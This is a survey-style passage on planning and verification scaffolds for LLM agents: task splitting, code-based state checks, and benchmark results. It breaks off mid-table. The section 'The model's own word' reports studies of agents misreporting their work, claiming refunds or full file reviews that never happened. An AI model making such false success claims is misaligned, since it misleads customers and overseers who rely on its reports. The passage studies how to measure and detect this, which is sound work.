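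Splitting helped most in TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft. The agent has commands to get an item, craft an item from ingredients, and list what it holds. Some ingredients must be crafted first. A beehive, for example, takes planks and honeycomb, and the planks have their own recipe, so the task forms a tree. The test items have trees two to four levels deep.

| Recipe depth | ReAct | ADaPT | Average depth ADaPT needed to succeed |
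|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 78.2% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 38.7% | 2.8 |

ReAct's figures here are too low to fit its overall 19%, probably because it was given extra steps only in the overall comparison. Prasad and colleagues take the last column as a sign that ADaPT adapts to the complexity of the task. But the planner's prompt allows only one recipe per plan, so each split goes down exactly one level of the tree, which partly explains why the two depths match. TextCraft suits ADaPT unusually well because the recipes show where every split should go.

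In all three environments, the success rate rose when the depth limit went from 1 (the executor alone) to 2, and rose again at 3. The second increase suggests that some subtasks in the first plan were still too large.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the executor, using 60 ALFWorld development games. In one version, GPT-3.5 saw only examples of single skills, never a complete task. This executor solved 2 games (3.3%) alone and 25 (41.7%) with ADaPT. The model was the same in both cases, so a planner can make up for much of an executor's inability to combine skills. However, the planner's prompt explained how to combine them, and the executor's prompt did not.

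### REPL-Plan: a new session for each subtask

ADaPT splits a task only after a failure, whereas in REPL-Plan the model names a subtask whenever it needs one. Liu, Wang and colleagues presented REPL-Plan at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2025). Their 2024 preprint reports the same results.

A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is an interactive programming session like a Python prompt. The model writes a line or a short block of code, the program runs it and shows the output, and the model writes more. The function `act` sends an action to the environment. Suppose the goal is to put two apples on a side table:

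```python
places = ["fridge 1", "countertop 1", "garbage can 1"]
find_and_take("apple", places)
act("go to side table 1")
act("put apple 3 in/on side table 1")
find_and_take("apple", places)
```

`find_and_take` is undefined, so Python would normally stop with an error. REPL-Plan's scaffold catches the error, prompts the model to describe the missing subtask, and opens a new session for it. The new session has its own history and none of the first session's variables. It gets the object and the list of places through `get_args` and returns its result through `answer`. Inside it, the model might loop over the places and call `see_object`, another undefined function. This call opens a third session, where the model reads the observation and returns true or false. The second call to `find_and_take` resumes the session from the first call, so the model can reuse the code it wrote for the first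 apple.

The main advantage of this design is that each session has a separate context. The first session's context shows only that the agent now has an apple, not every place it searched. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method that works mostly in text. A "thread" of model output can start child threads, which return only what the parent needs. A follow-up, *Beyond Context Limits* (2025), trains models to split problems this way and removes finished subtasks from their working memory.

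REPL-Plan also lets the model correct mistakes as it goes. If a line causes an error, the model sees the error message and can write a new line without restarting the program.

### Results and what 25 tasks can show

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for ALFWorld and the easier WebShop setting, and GPT-4o-mini for the other settings. The figures for the live shops are percentages of the score one of the researchers achieved by hand.

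| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop, 3 products a page | WebShop, 10 products a page | Live shops, simple | Live shops, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.7% | 37% | – | 86.7% | 17.6% |
| ADaPT | 82.1% | 44% | – | – | – |
| THREAD | 95.5% | 49% | 21% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| REPL-Plan | 97.0% | 47% | 37% | 86.7% | 39.6% |

In the first two settings, REPL-Plan and THREAD performed practically equally, with a gap of two games in ALFWorld. When each page listed ten products, REPL-Plan did much better, and its success rate rose to 52% when its code compared the top 20 products instead of the top 3. A loop suits this kind of work because the program keeps track of which products the agent has already opened.

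The comparison with THREAD on GPT-4o-mini is not entirely fair, because THREAD's prompts were written for GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent repeated itself endlessly until Liu and colleagues added a workaround. THREAD's low scores may therefore be due more to a poor match between prompt and model than to a weakness of splitting tasks in text.

The live tests used five real shopping sites, with one simple and one complex task on each and three attempts per task. One simple task was to add any laptop to the cart. One complex task was to go through the search results and add every printer that prints at least 12 pages a minute. The pages were 4,000 to 20,000 tokens long, compared with at most 500 in WebShop. In one complex task, ReAct kept returning to a keyboard it had already checked. REPL-Plan generated a link number that didn't exist in the same task, but its loop moved on to the next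 product. Even so, REPL-Plan reached less than half of the human score. With only five complex tasks, one site could change the average a lot.

Liu and colleagues removed or damaged parts of REPL-Plan and ran each version on 25 WebShop requests to find out which parts matter.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% (13 of 25) | 44% (11) |
| Small coding errors in the examples | 52% (13) | 40% (10) |
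| No separate sessions for subtasks | 24% (6) | 20% (5) |
| One worked subtask removed | 28% (7) | 16% (4) |

A result of 13 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of about 34% to 70%, and 6 out of 25 with about 11% to 43% (95% intervals). Because these ranges overlap, the fall from 52% to 24% is only moderate evidence that separate sessions help, and it doesn't show how much. The second model's similar fall makes chance a less likely explanation, although both models probably faced the same requests. The result for coding errors is even weaker evidence, because it rules out a very large loss but a loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

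The last row of the table shows how much REPL-Plan depends on splits that people wrote. Its WebShop prompt contains example sessions for writing a query, choosing a product, checking requirements and buying. Liu and colleagues removed the session that counts how many of the requirements a product meets, so the model had to work out that subtask from its name and the remaining examples. It succeeded in about half of the attempts. In one failed attempt, for an ottoman bench, the model's code looked for the requirements in the request itself instead of on the product page, so any product would appear to match.

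### Where the difficulty goes

One objection to splitting a task is that it only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to find a good split and each subtask needs information from the earlier ones. The ottoman example and the planner's prompt in ADaPT both fit this objection.

Starting a call with a fresh context removes useful facts along with distracting ones. In ALFWorld, ADaPT passes on only the last successful action, and only from subtasks that succeeded. If the executor searches six cabinets without finding a mug, the next call has no record of which six. The designers chose different information for each environment. In WebShop, the planner receives the current page and the failed subtasks, and the executor receives a matching product's number. In TextCraft, ADaPT passes on the list of items the agent holds.

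Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, measured how much the hand-over matters. ReAcTree works much like ADaPT, except that the model can split a subtask at any point without failing first. Each subtask has its own context. An optional shared record lists where the agent has seen each movable object, and the agent can look up a location during any subtask. Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on 100 household tasks in homes with several rooms, using two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In most conditions the model also received examples from similar past tasks or subtasks.

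| Agent | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10% | 26% |
| ReAct with shared record | 13% | 31% |
| ReAcTree | 18% | 48% |
| ReAcTree with shared record | 37% | 61% |
| ReAct, one fixed example, no record | 7% | 13% |
| ReAcTree, one fixed example, no record | 2% | 31% |

The shared record raised ReAcTree's success rate by 13 points with the large model and 19 with the small one, but raised ReAct's by only 3 to 5. ReAct gains less because its single context already contains everything the agent has seen. ReAcTree splits the context, and the record restores information lost in the split.

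The last two rows show the effect of splitting without most of the help that came with it. When both agents had just one fixed example, splitting more than doubled the large model's success but made the small one do worse. Choi and colleagues think the 7B model couldn't follow the more complicated example. Splitting does move the difficulty, then, but it can still improve a capable model's results.

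Choi and colleagues attributed only 4 of the best version's 39 failures to a missing or wrong subtask. They attributed 13 to poor searching, 12 to mistakes in execution and 10 to ambiguous instructions. When ReAcTree could join subtasks only in sequence, and not as alternatives like those ADaPT's Or allows, the large model's success rate fell from 61% to 46%.

Splitting also took more time. On 19 tasks that both agents solved using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the shared record, ReAcTree took an average of 199 seconds and ReAct took 109.

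### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task as finely as possible, so that every subtask is a single step. The paper tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and MAKER correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks.

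Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. MAKER asked for several answers to each step and accepted one once it was *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the probability of accepting the right one is

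$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If the model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, then without voting it would almost certainly make a mistake within a few thousand moves. With *k* = 3, the value used in the experiment, the error rate falls to about one in a billion per step, so a million-step run has about a 99.9% chance of containing no errors.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, since voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, so MAKER discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens. It also discarded answers in the wrong format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

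Meyerson and colleagues argue that steps must be tiny. If each call makes *m* moves, two answers agree only when all *m* moves match. Apart from a small change in the number of votes needed, the cost of the whole run grows in proportion to 1/*p*^(*m*−1), where *p* is the chance that a single move is correct. For calls of 100 moves, this factor is about 34,000 if the model gets one move in ten wrong, but only about 1.1 if it gets one in a thousand wrong. With a model this accurate, the formula gives little reason to prefer single moves. The case for them depends on the model making more errors per move when it writes longer answers, which Meyerson and colleagues expect but did not test in this experiment.

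The Towers of Hanoi has several properties that made the result possible:

- The prompt contains a complete strategy, so the model never has to plan. A short conventional program could solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge.
- Nothing is hidden. The position of the disks and the last move are all that the next call needs, so the hand-over is short and complete.
- The steps are all alike, and people fixed their size in advance.
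- Under the strategy, each step has one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match.

ALFWorld and WebShop lack most of these. If the mug is in a closed cabinet, ten calls may all wrongly vote for the fridge, because none of them has information about where the mug is. In WebShop, two sensible search queries may share hardly any words, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer. MAKER is strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long list of tiny subtasks when someone supplies the method and the full state. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks people can break down this far, though they report promising early results with a version that splits long multiplications by itself.

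## Programs that check the state of the world

MAKER could vote on each move because the prompt contained the positions of all the disks. An agent in a household or a shop can't see the full state of its surroundings, so it needs another way to find out whether a subtask has worked before it starts the next one. A state check, usually a line or two of code, tests whether the world matches the plan at that point.

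Checks can run at three points, shown here for the task of putting a clean lettuce on the dining table.

| Check | When it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before an action | The agent is holding the lettuce and standing at the sink |
| Postcondition | After an action | The game replied that the agent cleaned the lettuce |
| Goal check | At the end | A clean lettuce is on the dining table |

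A precondition check can stop an action that is bound to fail. A postcondition check also detects failures that nobody foresaw, though only after the action. Every subtask in an incomplete plan can succeed, so only a goal check detects a subtask that the planner left out.

The agent sees only part of the world's state *s*ₜ, so code can't directly test whether a condition *F*(*s*ₜ) that the plan needs is true. Instead, the check computes an answer *φ*(*c*ₜ) from the context *c*ₜ, for example from the game's last reply or the scaffold's record of what the agent is holding. The check is right when *φ*(*c*ₜ) and *F*(*s*ₜ) agree.

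### ProgPrompt: assertions with recovery actions

An early version of this idea for language models came from robotics, where *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write household plans as short programs. The prompt listed the robot's actions as imported functions, named the objects in the room, and gave three example programs. The model then completed a function such as `microwave_salmon()`.

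The example programs contained assertions, which are statements that a condition must hold. Each one came with a recovery action for when it didn't. In ProgPrompt's notation, putting a lettuce in the fridge might look like this:

```
assert('close' to 'fridge')
    else: find('fridge')
assert('fridge' is 'opened')
    else: open('fridge')
putin('lettuce', 'fridge')
```

This resembles Python, although a real Python `assert` has no `else`. Both assertions are precondition checks. In the tests, the VirtualHome simulator supplied the true properties of the relevant objects, and a language model used them to judge whether each assertion held.

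Singh and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each, with and without assertions. The success rate was 34% with assertions and 28% without, a difference of three attempts out of 50. When they removed the comments that explain each part of the program, the rates were 30% with assertions and 18% without, a difference of six attempts. Both results favour assertions, but neither is strong evidence.

The recovery actions also had gaps. If the agent found an object in a closed cabinet, the program might not include a step to open the cabinet before grabbing the object. Singh and colleagues used no assertions in their tests on a physical robot arm, because their equipment couldn't track the state of the table reliably. One of the robot's sorting runs failed because of the gripper, which is the kind of failure a postcondition check is meant to catch.

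A recovery action written in advance covers only the problem its author thought of. In *CAPE*, Sundara Raman, Cohen and colleagues instead asked the model for a correction after a precondition failed. People defined the preconditions of each skill, and a program outside the model tested them. One version told the model only that the task had failed, another told it which action had failed, and a third also told it which precondition was unmet. In the third version, a model that had tried to put cereal in the pantry would be told that it was not holding the cereal, and could reply with "Grab cereal".

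In VirtualHome, human raters judged 49.6% of CAPE's plans correct, compared with 28.9% for SayCan, an earlier method that scores possible actions by how useful and how feasible they seem. CAPE needs a person to write the preconditions, while ProgPrompt and AdaPlanner have the model write them.

### AdaPlanner: a plan written as a Python function

AdaPlanner combines checks with replanning. The planner writes the whole plan as a Python function, `solution(agent, start_from=1)`. A comment at the top summarises the plan, each subtask has a numbered label, and an assertion at the end of each subtask tests whether it worked. The prompt describes the available actions with sample replies from the game and includes one solved task of the same type. It tells the model to give each step a number, a reason and an assertion. A separate model call then checks the function for syntax errors.

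The program runs most steps without calling the model. If the plan is to search ten cabinets, a loop visits them, opens the closed ones and looks for the object's name in the environment's reply. The program calls a function, `ask_LLM()`, to have the model make a guess or read free text. In the game ALFWorld, it uses `ask_LLM()` to sort the furniture by how likely each piece is to hold a lettuce, and to find the lettuce's number in a reply that lists several objects. Later commands need that number because the game accepts "take lettuce 2" but not "take lettuce".

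When an assertion fails, AdaPlanner goes through these steps:

1. The program stops and produces an error report with the number of the failed step, the agent's location, what it is holding, and its last three actions with the game's replies.
2. The planner reads the report, the task and the solved example, and writes a new function. It doesn't see its old one, because GPT-3's context was too short to hold it.
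3. Another model call compares the two functions and returns the number of the first step that differs.
4. The new function starts from that step. The variables keep their values, so the agent doesn't have to search for the lettuce again.

Unlike with Reflexion, the agent stays in the same attempt throughout.

### The lettuce example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with a plan that forgets two actions. The first two steps find a lettuce. The third step, shortened here, tries to clean it:

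```python
# [Step 3] Clean the lettuce
if start_from <= 3:
    number = ask_LLM("Which lettuce is listed here? " + observation)
    lettuce = "lettuce " + number
    observation = agent.clean(lettuce, "sinkbasin 1")
    assert "clean" in observation, agent.report()
```

The agent hasn't picked up the lettuce or gone to the sink, so the game replies "Nothing happens". That doesn't contain the word "clean", so the assertion fails. The error report places the agent beside a toilet with nothing in its hands. The planner can infer both omissions from this, and it replaces the third step with two new ones:

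```python
# [Step 3] Take the lettuce
if start_from <= 3:
    number = ask_LLM("Which lettuce is listed here? " + observation)
    lettuce = "lettuce " + number
    observation = agent.take(lettuce, place)
    assert agent.holding == lettuce, agent.report()

# [Step 4] Clean it at the sink
if start_from <= 4:
    agent.goto("sinkbasin 1")
    observation = agent.clean(lettuce, "sinkbasin 1")
    assert "clean" in observation, agent.report()
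```

The program resumes at step 3, and a fifth step puts the lettuce on the table. The mistake led to one rejected command and a few extra model calls.

The example shows how the mechanism works, but it probably isn't a typical run. AdaPlanner's solved example for cleaning tasks is this same task and includes both missing actions, so a planner with that example in its prompt would be unlikely to omit them.

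In a real GPT-3.5 trajectory from the paper's appendix, the goal was to put a watch in a safe, but the plan was to search for the safe instead of the watch. The agent found the safe, opened it and saw two cellphones, but the program still tried to take "watch 1" from it. The game returned "Nothing happens", and no check stopped the program, so it went on to try to put down a watch it wasn't holding. An assertion failed only at that point. The agent then started again from step 1 with a new plan to look for the watch, found it on a dresser and completed the task.

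### AdaPlanner's results

Sun and colleagues tested AdaPlanner on the 134 unseen ALFWorld games in 2023.

| Method | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.9% (83 games) | 47.8% (64) |
| Reflexion | 88.1% (118) | 53.0% (71) |
| AdaPlanner | 91.8% (123) | 80.6% (108) |

In the GPT-3 column, Reflexion used a version of GPT-3.5 to write its comments on failed attempts. AdaPlanner won only five more games than Reflexion in that column but 37 more with GPT-3.5, so its structure seems to have helped more with the model that was worse at these tasks. Under ReAct and Reflexion, the GPT-3.5 agents often tried impossible actions, such as asking members of the household for help. Code that calls a fixed list of functions makes such actions less likely.

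With GPT-3, AdaPlanner did worst on the "pick two" games, solving 8 of 17 while Reflexion solved 16. It missed only two games across the other five task types. It averaged 15.6 steps, compared with 25.8 for ReAct.

AdaPlanner succeeded 91.1% of the time on nine small web tasks, such as forwarding an email, in which the page changes in response to the agent. It can also save its successful plans as examples for later tasks, keeping only those that raise the success rate. With a single human-written example for all of ALFWorld, saving plans this way raised success on the five harder task types from 19% to 38%.

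These are old models, and the gap between methods has narrowed. In 2026, ReAct with Qwen3.8-Max and no assertions did slightly better on the same games than AdaPlanner had with GPT-3.5.

### How much of the gain comes from the checks

When Sun and colleagues removed the code from AdaPlanner, its success rate fell from 81% to 46% on ALFWorld and from 93% to 66% on the web tasks. They conclude that the code is essential. However, the result is only weak evidence about the assertions, because the team removed the code by translating the solved examples, plans and actions into plain language. This also removed the loops that search every container and the variables that store an object's number, and it changed the format the model had to write in. The paper's ablations don't include a version that keeps the Python and deletes only the assertions, which would have isolated their effect.

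They also ran a more informative experiment, varying how many times AdaPlanner could rewrite its plan. Success rose with each additional rewrite. AdaPlanner rewrites its plan only after an assertion fails, so this gain does depend on the checks. Judging by the scale of their plot, the gain was at most about 15 points on ALFWorld, so much of the 35-point fall probably has other causes.

*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares checks written as code with the same kind of rules written as text. The rules described which actions are possible in ALFWorld. For example, an agent can't pick up an object when its hands are full. A GPT-4o agent either read the rules in its prompt or had a Python program test each proposed action against them. It played 50 games in each condition.

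| Rules | Success | Actions the game rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (44 games) | 21.6% |
| In the prompt | 84% (42) | 12.1% |
| In a program | 94% (47) | 11.0% |
| In both | 92% (46) | 4.7% |

Rules in the prompt prevented nearly as many rejected actions as rules in a program, but with the prompt rules the agent solved five fewer of the 50 games. Wen and colleagues suggest that the prompt rules made the agent too cautious. A difference of five games could easily be chance, but the program's checks also helped in the test on all 134 games, where removing them lowered success from 94.8% to 85.8%, or by 12 games. This test is better evidence for executable checks than AdaPlanner's ablation, because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

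### How a check can be wrong

A check makes a false pass when it succeeds although the condition is false, and a false alarm when it fails although the condition is true. A missing check is a condition that the plan relies on but no code tests. A simple constructed case shows how easily a false pass can occur. An agent is looking for a pen, and its program searches like this:

```python
for place in places:
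    observation = agent.goto(place)
    if "closed" in observation:
        observation = agent.open_receptacle(place)
    if "pen" in observation:
        break
assert "pen" in observation
```

Python's `in` matches the letters "pen" anywhere in the text, so the loop also stops at a pencil. It stops at an empty drawer too, because the game's reply to opening it contains "open". The assertion after the loop can't catch either mistake because it uses the same test. Searching for the whole word followed by a number, with `re.search(r"\bpen \d", observation)`, fixes both problems.

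In AdaPlanner, the next subtask would probably expose the error. The program would query the model for the pen's number and try to take a pen that isn't there, and then the check on `agent.holding` would fail. This second check works because it uses different evidence from the first. But if the rewritten plan contained the same loop, the agent would stop at the same drawer.

AdaPlanner's own prompt contains a related mistake. Its solved example for the lamp tasks is about examining a bowl, and the error message below the test refers to a missing bowl, but the code tests for "pen", apparently left over from another task. GPT-3 still solved all 18 lamp games with this prompt, so it seems to have copied the structure of the example without the error.

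Here are some more cases, all constructed except the last two.

| Case | What the code tests | What is true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reply | "lettuce 1" is in `observation`, which still holds the reply from the sink | The agent failed to put the lettuce on the table | False pass |
| Wrong condition | The agent is at the sink | The lettuce is still dirty | False pass |
| Already there | The reply to "go to safe 1" is not "Nothing happens" | The agent was already at the safe, so the game had nothing to do | False alarm |
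| Watch and safe (AdaPlanner) | The agent has found the safe | The watch is somewhere else | Wrong condition, so a false pass |
| Closed cabinet (ProgPrompt) | Nothing | The robot can't reach the object | Missing check |

A planner that writes its own checks can build its mistakes into them. In the watch case, the planner misunderstood which object to look for and based both the search and its check on that misunderstanding. Such a check can show that the agent did what the planner intended, but it can't show whether the planner understood the task.

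False passes usually do the most harm. After a false alarm, the agent wastes a few steps or rewrites a plan that was fine. After a false pass, it continues as if the condition had been met, and the mistake may stay hidden until a later check uses different evidence. A missing check has the same direct effect, but a false pass also leaves a record that the condition was met, which may mislead the planner or a person reading the log. A false pass is most damaging just before a commit action, because a later check comes too late to prevent the action.

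False alarms can still make a check not worth having. Suppose the condition fails with probability *q*. The check passes wrongly with probability *β* when the condition is false and raises a false alarm with probability *α* when it is true. If *C*_go is the cost of continuing with a false condition and *C*_re is the cost of stopping to replan, and replanning solves the problem, then the check pays off when

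$$q(1-\beta)\,(C_{\text{go}}-C_{\text{re}}) > (1-q)\,\alpha\,C_{\text{re}}$$

For example, suppose the condition fails one time in ten, the check catches nine failures out of ten, and it raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The check is then worthwhile if continuing wrongly is more than 1.5 times as bad as replanning. If the condition fails only one time in a hundred, continuing wrongly has to be more than 6.5 times as bad. A check for a rare problem is therefore worthwhile only if it raises very few false alarms or prevents a very serious mistake.

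### The model's own word

A scaffold can rely on the model's own report of whether it has finished, instead of a programmed check. ADaPT's prompt instructs the executor to write "task completed" when it judges that it has succeeded and "task failed" when it can't go on. ADaPT splits a subtask only after a reported failure, so if the executor wrongly writes "task completed", the unfinished subtask isn't split into smaller ones.

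Prasad and colleagues tested these completion judgements by comparing the model's estimate of its success rate with the rate measured by the environment. The model overestimated its success slightly in ALFWorld and TextCraft, and by more than 30 points in WebShop. They attribute the difference to how clear-cut the tasks are, since an agent either has a crafted item or doesn't, while a product can partly match a request.

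WebShop's strict word matching, which also marks many expert shoppers' purchases as failures, may account for some of the gap. The small gaps in the other two worlds don't prove that the model judged individual tasks well, because false reports of success and of failure partly cancel out in an overall rate.

Newer models also report success wrongly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program that compared the final database with the correct result found that the agents had failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of these failures, the agent's last message said that it had done the job. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking,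 which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also looked at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things like email and payments. An agent can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In the published runs, which used older models such as GPT-4o, the ReAct and plan-and-execute agents always wrote "success" when they finished, so the status did not show whether they had completed the task. Two other types of agent sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 76% of their failed attempts that had a recorded status.

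In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of claim. They asked agents to review a set of files and report what they had covered. A program then searched the record of each run for text from every file, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. All the files fitted into the models' contexts, so the agents could have read everything.

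The twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have reviewed every file or didn't mention that it had missed any.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
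| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

A language model sorted the reports into these categories using the program's list of covered files, so it didn't have to work out the coverage itself. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

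The agents that made these false reports ran in their makers' ordinary coding tools or, for the open models, in Claude Code, so no plan-then-execute scaffold caused the reports. But a scaffold that moves to the next subtask whenever the executor reports success will act on such reports. A program can easily count the uncovered files, so for this task a designer could replace the agent's judgement that the work is complete with a state check.

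### Checkers kept apart from the actor

Other models were poor judges of an agent's work when Advani tested five of them on the customer-service conversations, with several prompts each. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached only 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing messages, which are typical of false successes.

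A simple word-counting classifier, trained on labelled conversations, reached about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose cases for human review, and comparing the agent's claims directly with the database when more is at stake.

Separate access to the state may matter more than a separate model. False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail conversations, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in the telecom conversations, where a simulated customer could check the state of the phone or account. Advani warns that telecom is only one domain and differs from the others in other ways too. Still, an agent has less opportunity to report a false success when the customer can see that the phone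 doesn't work.

A program can also detect the failure and leave the diagnosis to a model. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) tests this on long household tasks in a simulator. When a subtask fails, the model first decides whether the subtask matters. For example, an agent that can't clean a mug because it is already clean should move on. If the subtask matters, the model looks for a missing precondition, such as an empty hand, and adds subtasks to meet it. If it finds none, it looks for a workaround. If the goal still isn't met when the plan ends, the model gets one more chance to add missing steps.

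With GPT-4o, this procedure raised success from 24.9% to 36.5% in familiar rooms and from 22.1% to 31.2% in new ones. Putting the same information into a single prompt with step-by-step reasoning gave 30.9% and 27.5%, respectively. However, the simulator gave the model accurate information about the objects, and the last stage also needs a goal check that detects failure. A robot in a real home would have to get both some other way.

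The program in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* checks actions before the agent takes them, using rules derived from earlier games. An agent first played 50 training games, in which 644 actions were accepted and 159 rejected. A model compared the two groups, proposed 17 rules and turned each into a Python function. Wen and colleagues then ran every function on all the recorded actions and discarded the two that blocked at least one valid action. Of the rest, they kept the six that together caught the most rejected actions.

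During a test game, the program records the places and objects the agent has seen and what the agent is holding. If a proposed action breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and can try again up to five times, after which its last proposal goes ahead anyway. A rule that wrongly rejects a necessary action can therefore delay it but can't block it permanently.

The methods in this section differ in where the evidence comes from, who judges it, and what happens after a failed check.

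| Method | Evidence | Who judges | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | The simulator's true state | A language model | Run a recovery action from the plan |
| CAPE | The environment's state | Code with human-written preconditions | The model proposes a correction |
| AdaPlanner | The game's replies and a record of the agent's state | Code written by the planner | Rewrite the plan and resume |
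| ADaPT | The executor's own context | The executor | Split the subtask |
| Farag and colleagues | Failed actions and the simulator's object data | The simulator, then a model for the diagnosis | Skip, add or replace subtasks |
| Wen and colleagues (*Aligning Progress and Feasibility*) | A record built from the game's replies | Code tested on earlier games | The agent proposes another action |

All of these checks work best for conditions that someone can state exactly. For WebShop, Wen and colleagues ended up with two rules: the agent may search only on a page that has a search box, and it may click only on something that is on the page. Their complete agent, which also reused plans from successful attempts, succeeded on 51 of 100 requests, compared with 32 for ReAct. Neither rule tests whether the product is what the customer asked for, so the agent may click "Buy Now" whenever the button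 is on the page, even if the product is the wrong colour.

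## Whether agents carry out the plans they write

A state check shows whether the world matches the plan at one point, but not whether the agent followed the plan. An agent can reach the goal after ignoring a good plan, or fail after following a poor one exactly. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) therefore measure three properties that a success rate doesn't separate. Quality is how well the plan suits the goal and the available tools, judged from the plan alone. Adherence is the share of the plan's steps that the agent completes. Order is whether the agent carries out the steps in the planned sequence.

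One of the paper's ALFWorld plans has six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The first run in this table comes from the paper, and the other two are made-up examples.

| Run | Steps completed | Order kept | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has to try a second countertop to find the mug, then does the rest as planned | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
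| The agent happens to see the mug in the sink, takes it, cleans it and carries on | 5 of 6 | No, it never went to the countertop | Yes |
| The agent does the first five steps and then reaches the step limit | 5 of 6 | No, the last step is missing | No |

In the second run, the agent was right to depart from the plan, because going to the countertop would have wasted a step.

### Plans as text and plans enforced by code

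Oota and colleagues compare three agents. One has no plan, one has its plan as text in the prompt, and one gets its subtasks from code that enforces the plan. The first two use the same ReAct loop. For the third, the code runs one of four patterns.

| Pattern | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Hands over the steps of a fixed plan one at a time, with no replanning |
| Sequential | Hands over one step, then lets a replanner revise the rest |
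| Hierarchical | Has the model split the goal into subgoals, up to three levels deep, and hands over the resulting actions in order |
| Search | Has the model write up to four different plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best attempt |

In the predefined, hierarchical and search patterns, the ALFWorld prompts label the subtask a "HINT" and include an instruction to ignore it if the task needs something else. The code guarantees that the model receives the steps in order, but not that it follows them.

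Code can also enforce part of a plan by withholding tools. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe a planning mode they built for Microsoft Excel. In early experiments, they gave a single agent instructions for both planning and acting, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning or the plan during execution. They split it into two agents. The planning agent has no tools for editing the spreadsheet, and the acting agent can tick off the plan's steps but can't rewrite them. This reliably blocks those edits, though the acting agent could still do something that isn't in the plan.

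### How often agents kept to the order

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B with built-in reasoning switched on. The tasks were the 134 ALFWorld games, 204 tasks from WebArena, 1,341 from Mind2Web, another web benchmark, and 500 from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent must fix a real bug in a code repository. Agents could take at most 24 steps per task, about half the usual limit in ALFWorld. The researchers ran most conditions three times.

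When the agent had its plan as text, a program checked whether the agent followed the steps in order. The program first removed anything in the plan that wasn't an action. It counted the order as kept only if it could match every remaining step, in sequence, to something the agent did. The agent could take other actions in between.

| Order kept, plan as text | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
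| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On the three benchmarks other than WebArena, every model broke the plan's order in most runs. The paper's summary gives the share of runs that kept to the order on these benchmarks as 22% to 45%, but that range leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Longer plans did much worse, as the ALFWorld results show.

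| Steps in the plan (ALFWorld) | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
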